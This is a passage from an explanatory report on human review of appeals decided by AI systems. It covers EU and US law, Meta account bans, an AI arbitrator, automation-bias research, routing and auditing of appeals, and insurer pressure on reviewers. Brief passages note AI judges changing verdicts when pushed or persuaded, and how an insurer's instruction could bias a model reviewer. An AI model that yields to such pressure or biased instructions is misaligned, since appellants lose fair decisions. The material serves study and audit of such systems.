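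The operator can also test the reviewer on real appeals whose right outcomes nobody knows. Software can have the reviewer decide an angry letter with and without its insults. Some decisions will differ by chance, so the operator should also submit identical copies of a letter and measure how often the decisions differ. This check applies the idea behind consistency training and has the same limit, because a reviewer that wrongly refuses both versions will pass.

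After replacing the model, the operator has to restart the count of clean trials, because the old model's 300 don't apply to the new one. At ten test appeals a day, collecting another 300 would take a month, during which real people would be relying on a reviewer with an unknown error rate. The operator should therefore run the full matched test on the new model before switching, and keep the old one available in case the live checks reveal a problem.

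## Human reviewers and the legal right to contest a decision

An operator may have to offer its customers human review even if it has tested its AI reviewer thoroughly. Several laws now entitle people to an explanation of an automated decision, a way to contest it and sometimes human review. They differ in which decisions they cover and how much the human reviewer must do.

### What European law requires

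Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires a platform that removes a post or suspends an account to give the user clear and specific reasons. These include the facts and the rule it relied on, whether automation found the content or made the decision, and how to challenge the result. Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, though small companies are exempt. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means". The article does not specify whether a person must read every complaint or may oversee a system that answers most of them. Article 21 also allows the user to take the dispute to a certified outside body, such as Appeals Centre Europe.

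The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any decision that uses personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A company can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if the person explicitly consents or if a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

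A company can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm" on an automated decision. Official guidance from 2018 requires the human to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. Britain has since replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which permits more automated decisions but keeps the right to human intervention.

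Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on an AI system that the Act lists as high-risk, and the decision seriously affects someone's health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The listed systems include those that mark students' work, assess people for public benefits or help courts and arbitrators decide cases.

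The start date of Article 86 is not entirely clear. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, it applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems, which are in Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, but Chapter III also contains the rules that define a high-risk system, so a company could argue that postponing Chapter III delays Article 86 too.

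If the laptop claim arose in the EU, the policyholder would have to rely on the GDPR. The Digital Services Act doesn't cover insurers, and the AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance but not claims for water-damaged electronics. A fully automated refusal of £1,150 probably has a legal effect under the GDPR, since it denies a payment under a contract. The policyholder could therefore ask for a person to review the refusal, and that person would need the authority to approve the payment.

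### American rules on refusing treatment

American law has no general equivalent of Article 22, but it regulates insurers' refusals to cover medical care. Medicare Advantage insurers must have a physician or another health professional with suitable expertise review any refusal on medical grounds before they issue it. If the patient appeals, someone who was not involved in the first decision must decide the appeal. An insurer that upholds its own refusal must send the case to an independent reviewer, even if the patient doesn't ask.

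A 2023 federal rule also requires these insurers to consider each patient's circumstances. The agency that runs Medicare said in guidance on the rule that an insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, but may not end the care based on the prediction alone.

Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another qualified professional, not AI, may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Insurers may still approve requests automatically, which is sensible because a patient has no reason to appeal an approval. However, the law gives insurers a reason to keep the human review as short as possible.

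### Meta's account bans

Meta has promised that people will make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts, but many users who lost their accounts in 2026 describe a different process.

Jasmine Ault, who lives in Toronto, lost a 20-year-old Facebook account and two Instagram accounts on 24 September. The Canadian Press' *Canadian says Meta won’t let her talk to a human* (2026) reports that she could reach only AI chatbots, which couldn't resolve the problem. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) cites a CBC News report that Meta closed her case within minutes of the appeal and allowed no second one. Meta never told her which rule the Facebook account had broken.

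Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, summarises similar cases from the New York Times. Camille Hanson and her husband taught English to nearly a million followers until Meta accused the couple of fraud and deception. Meta rejected their appeal after a week and told them they could not request another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs an organisation called JuneteenthNY, lost accounts over alleged child abuse material after hackers had taken control of the accounts. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta staff on LinkedIn, but Meta acted only after the newspaper intervened. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking for explanations and human review of appeals.

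Meta replied that its new system makes 13% fewer mistakes than human staff, and that its older tools had banned all five accounts the Times asked about. So the new system may not have caused those bans, but that doesn't explain why the appeals failed. The users' reports don't prove that software decided the appeals, either. A person can reject an appeal within minutes, and Meta may count a few seconds of human attention as a final decision. Someone in Ault's position can't tell whether software or a person rejected the appeal.

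The Hansons run their business from Portugal, so the Digital Services Act should have entitled them to reasons, a complaint decided under the supervision of qualified staff, and access to an outside body. But figures from Appeals Centre Europe, one such body, show that Meta hardly ever sends it the content behind a suspension. Ault, in Canada, has no comparable right. Meta's Oversight Board can't help either, because its charter does not let it hear users' appeals over disabled accounts.

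In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a case referred by Meta, the Oversight Board upheld the permanent ban of an Instagram user who had posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. More than 750 people sent comments, mostly about their own bans. Many had received reasons they didn't understand, and some complained that Meta had denied their appeals "within moments of submission". The Board concluded that an appeal is not effective if the company runs the same decision through the same automated process with the same inputs. It asked platforms to let users give written reasons and to assign human reviewers to borderline cases first. Because the case was a pilot, the Board stated these as principles and made no formal recommendations.

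Meta also made the opposite error in the same case. It missed both threats when they appeared, and reviewed them properly only after the journalist complained to acquaintances who worked there. Other users got their accounts back when a newspaper called. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) recounts that Meta apologised in October 2026 for suspending the Instagram account of the American protest movement "No Kings", after the ban made headlines. When ordinary appeals don't reach a person, only users with contacts or publicity do. Both are pressure in the sense used here, because neither bears on whether the user broke a rule.

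### A human arbitrator with an AI draft

A human arbitrator takes part in every case that the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator handles. After the parties have corrected the AI's summaries, the human arbitrator gives feedback on the AI's analysis of the key issues and then revises its draft award. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the association trained the tool on arbitrators' reasoning from more than 1,500 construction cases.

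Little is known about how the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator performs. Trend Hunter's *American Arbitration Association AI Arbitrator Is Now Available* (2026), a short item written with the help of AI, mentions a first official case by March 2026. Quinn Emanuel noted that same month that no award had yet appeared. The association reports "early results" of 20–25% faster resolution and savings of at least 35%, but does not say how many cases they come from. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke gives nearly the same figures as savings that the association expects. The numbers are best treated as a forecast until the association publishes a count of cases. They also cover only time and money. To learn whether the awards are right, the association could ask experienced arbitrators to decide a sample of the same files without seeing the AI's draft.

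The summary stage is worth copying because it lets each side point out a misread date or a missing exhibit before anyone has formed a view, when a correction is easiest to accept. The later stages are weaker, because the arbitrator reads the AI's analysis before writing anything, and the parties never see that analysis.

A party that loses in arbitration has little recourse. American courts can set aside an award for corruption, bias or serious unfairness, but generally not because the arbitrator got the facts or the law wrong. The human arbitrator is therefore the only real check on the AI's reasoning. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too much on AI. The article also asks how anyone could detect such reliance when the award contains no obvious sign of it, such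 as an invented precedent. One answer is to record what the arbitrator thought before seeing the AI's draft and what changed afterwards.

The association also sells a Resolution Simulator, which uses the same technology to predict how an arbitrator might analyse a case before anyone files it. This could lead people to drop hopeless claims. But a party could also test several versions of its argument and file the one with the most favourable prediction, as an appellant with three AI persuaders could do against the judges in Meta's study. Giving both parties access to the simulator would at least give them the same advantage.

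### Whether people correct the machine

Human reviewers can correct only the mistakes they notice, and a confident recommendation makes mistakes harder to notice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 45% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

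In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) found the same pattern with ordinary people and a chatbot. They gave 1,372 participants reasoning puzzles and an optional AI assistant, which they had secretly set to give right or wrong answers. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points above the no-assistant level when the assistant was right and 15 points below it when the assistant was wrong. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even after errors. Neither time pressure, which most moderators face, nor payment for correct answers removed the effect.

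Human reviewers do not always defer to an algorithm. In a trial in Wisconsin, Imai and colleagues randomly varied whether a judge saw an algorithm's bail recommendations. The recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and the algorithm alone generally did worse than the judge. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than either alone where people had outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone where the AI had outperformed people.

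These findings are a problem for laws that rely on a human to catch errors. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight required. Green warns that requiring oversight can also make a faulty system look acceptable, because people assume someone is checking it.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found in *To Trust or to Think* that people followed wrong AI advice less often if the design made them think first, for example by deciding for themselves before seeing the advice. Participants liked these designs least, so a company that chooses its review screen by staff preference may choose the wrong one. In an appeal, the reviewer should read the verified record and the disputed question, write down a provisional answer, and only then see the AI's verdict. The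 same order protects a second model from being influenced by the first model's decision.

### A quality check that changed nothing

Even experienced lawyers with time to read the file may correct little if their employer wants something other than corrections from them. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) studied a checking programme at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals. Between 2003 and 2016, the Board picked about one in twenty draft decisions at random, and a team of full-time attorneys checked these drafts for errors before the Board issued them. The random selection let the researchers compare checked decisions with unchecked ones, as in a medical trial.

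In internal data on nearly 600,000 cases, the check made no appreciable difference to how often veterans appealed to the court above the Board or how often that court found fault with the decision.

The Board's internal records suggested why. The programme also produced the accuracy rate that the Board reported as a measure of its performance, so flagging more errors would have made the Board look worse. The researchers concluded that the programme was probably ineffective by design, because meeting the accuracy target conflicted with correcting mistakes.

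It would be better for operators of AI adjudicators to separate correcting decisions on appeal from measuring accuracy, though most will be tempted to have one human team do both and to use its findings for the accuracy figure in the annual report. The people who correct decisions should not have a target for how many they uphold, and someone outside their department should measure accuracy on cases with known answers.

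### Which appeals should reach a person

Where the law entitles everyone to a human reviewer on request, the operator has to provide one. It must choose which of the remaining appeals its staff will review, and choosing at random can add more errors than it removes. Suppose an AI reviewer decides 10,000 appeals a month and gets 500 wrong, while the staff have time to review 1,000. They correct half of the wrong decisions they see and mistakenly change 5% of the right ones. Several models disagree about 1,000 of the appeals, including 300 of the 500 that the AI reviewer got wrong.

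| Appeals sent to a person | Wrong decisions among them | Corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 50 | 25 | 48 | 23 more mistakes |
| 1,000 on which models disagree | 300 | 150 | 35 | 115 fewer mistakes |

The same people do the same work in both rows. In general, if they correct a share *h* of wrong decisions and spoil a share *k* of right ones, review helps only when the error rate among the appeals they receive is above

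*k* ÷ (*h* + *k*).

Here that is 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 9%. Training reviewers to defer less raises *h*, but it may raise *k* as well.

In Meta's study of AI judges, disagreement between models helped to predict which verdicts would change under pressure. But disagreement can't reveal a mistake that every model makes. In the hypothetical example, 200 mistakes are among the 9,000 appeals on which the models agree, and staff who see only disagreements will never find them.

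To find out how many there are, the operator needs a random sample, like the one for auditing first decisions. If experts judged 200 of the agreed appeals each month, six months of samples would measure the 2.2% error rate to within about 0.8 percentage points. The operator should change a decision only when several experts agree that it was wrong. The experts' judgments could also serve as training data. According to heise online, Meta trained its moderation models partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals. If a company stops having people decide appeals, it stops producing such data, and its models will go on learning from old rules and old slang.

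High stakes can justify human review even when a mistake is unlikely. A 1% chance of wrongly deleting a 20-year-old account may matter more than a 20% chance of wrongly hiding one comment. The Oversight Board considers human review especially important for violations where Meta bans the account after a single offence, because an automated mistake would have very serious consequences. It is even more important if the accusation involves child abuse, as Rodney's did. But a serious charge doesn't make an appeal hard to decide, and an operator gains nothing by sending every such case to tired staff who have ten seconds for each, because reviewers need time in proportion to the stakes.

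Human reviewers are also needed when a rule is new. When an insurer adds a hardship clause, no past decisions show what counts as hardship, and several models may produce the same reading even though the insurer never intended it. People should decide the first few hundred appeals and write down their reasons, which can then be used to guide and test the model. They should do the same when events change how an old rule applies, such as when a slogan becomes a threat during a riot.

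An operator should not send an appeal to a person merely because the appellant is angry or threatens to call a journalist. If anger or threats get appellants a better reviewer, more of them will use those tactics. Software can record why each case went to a person, so that an auditor can see whether "press inquiry" appears more often than it should.

### When the institution wants a refusal

Pressure on a reviewer can come from the insurer as well as from the customer who appeals. The insurer keeps the money if the appeal fails and also pays the reviewer, so it can apply much more pressure than the customer can, without leaving a record in the file.

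Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, describe a system at the American insurer Cigna that checked tests and treatments against approved diagnoses and passed mismatches to doctors, who signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account and said the system sped up payment for routine care. Because a licensed doctor signed each refusal, the process would have satisfied a law that required only a doctor's signature.

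Targets can also make staff treat a recommendation as an order. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm to predict how long patients would need rehabilitation. According to a 2023 investigation by Ross and Herman for the health news site STAT, managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the prediction, and employees who didn't risked discipline. UnitedHealth replied that the tool was a guide and didn't make coverage decisions. Both accounts can be true, since staff may be afraid to contradict a tool that is officially only a guide. Experiments on deference can't measure the effect of this fear, because their participants lose nothing by disagreeing with the machine.

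Replacing a human reviewer with a model doesn't remove the institution's influence. An insurer can write "be sceptical of late evidence" into the instructions, and the model will apply it to every appeal, whereas some doctors would object or talk to a reporter. But an auditor can read a model's instructions and run the same appeals with and without that sentence, which isn't possible with a manager's spoken remark to a human reviewer. The audit has to measure reversal rates for both sound evidence and pressure, because an instruction to refuse nearly every appeal would look like an improvement if only the pressure reversal rate were measured.

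Article 21 of the Digital Services Act is a useful starting point for what independence requires. An outside body must be financially independent of both platforms and users, its members must have relevant expertise, and their pay must not depend on the outcome of disputes. For a reviewer inside a company, some further conditions follow from the cases above:

- The reviewer did not take part in the first decision and doesn't report to whoever did.
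- The reviewer can see the whole record and has enough time to read it.
- The reviewer can change the outcome without asking the department that would pay for it.
- Someone outside that department controls the AI's instructions, the choice of model and the test cases, and logs every change.

A second copy of the first model meets none of these conditions by itself. It has the same training and usually the same instructions, so its review is not really independent.

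Outside bodies can have interests of their own. Under Article 21, users choose which certified body hears their dispute and pay little or nothing, while the platform pays the fees if the user wins. A body that earns its income from cases may therefore attract more of them if it is known for favoring users. Whether or not any body does this, the incentive is a reason to test outside reviewers with cases whose answers are known, just as an insurer should test its own. The automatic transfer in Medicare Advantage avoids part of the problem because neither the patient nor the insurer picks the independent reviewer.

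### The argument over AI review

Supporters of AI review can point to its speed and language coverage. Meta (2026) reports that its support assistant typically answers in under five seconds, and that its new enforcement systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. Someone writing in a language that no moderator on shift can read may be better off with a model. AI also spares people from looking at the worst material. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group critical of automated moderation, considers this the technology's main benefit. EFF adds that the people who label such material to train the models bear a similar burden.

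Consistency is a weaker argument for AI adjudicators than it sounds. A single model applies one reading of the rules to everybody, which a thousand moderators can't do, but AI judges also change their verdicts when someone reorders the arguments or pushes back. And if the model has a consistent bias, the people it harms lose on appeal as well as the first time.

Meta expects to save billions of dollars a year by automating moderation, according to Financial Times figures in The Decoder, although Meta disputes that this is the motive. Human review of appeals alone may be more affordable than that total suggests. If people had spent two minutes on each of the 165 million decisions that users appealed to platforms under the Digital Services Act, the work would have taken 5.5 million hours. Over about two and a half years, that is roughly 1,300 full-time staff for all platforms in the EU together.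 At ten minutes each, it would take about 6,500. Teams of this size are large but possible for some of the richest companies in the world. Platforms would need more staff if the process attracted many more AI-written appeals.

The EFF wants human moderators to decide all of these appeals, and to do so promptly. That is one of eight recommendations it published in July 2026, which also include letting users explain context and using automation to help moderators without replacing them. The EFF also asks companies to audit their systems for bias, especially in languages with little training data. One of its examples is a leaked internal finding that Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. The figure is a poor guide to language models because those algorithms were an older kind of system, but it is better evidence that a company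 can know about a serious bias for some time before its users do.

The Oversight Board accepts more automation. *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) repeats the Board's view that language models could prevent wrongful removals and give users better explanations. It also lists the models' risks, including bias, invented facts and trouble with sarcasm and coded language, and restates the Board's demand for independent oversight and published data. The Board has had confidential early access to Meta's new system and is preparing guidance for the whole industry. In October 2026 it was still asking for comments on when a case should go to a person. In the June case, it said that AI should improve the review of appeals while people handle the borderline ones.

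The EFF and the Board agree about much of the work AI could do. Both would accept an AI that finds the overlooked registration and shows it to a person. ECNL, a European non-profit law centre, reviewed more than 200 papers for *Algorithmic gatekeepers*, which finds that the most promising uses of language models are helping moderators, sorting out complex cases, explaining decisions, speeding up appeals and spotting systemic errors.

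They disagree about who should decide a routine appeal that the model would probably get right. The pooled experiments support the Board's position, since adding a person to a machine that performs better than the person tends to make the result worse. But someone still has to show that the machine is better at appeals, and Meta's 13% figure doesn't show this. It covers enforcement decisions overall, whereas appeals contain a larger share of cases that the system has already got wrong.
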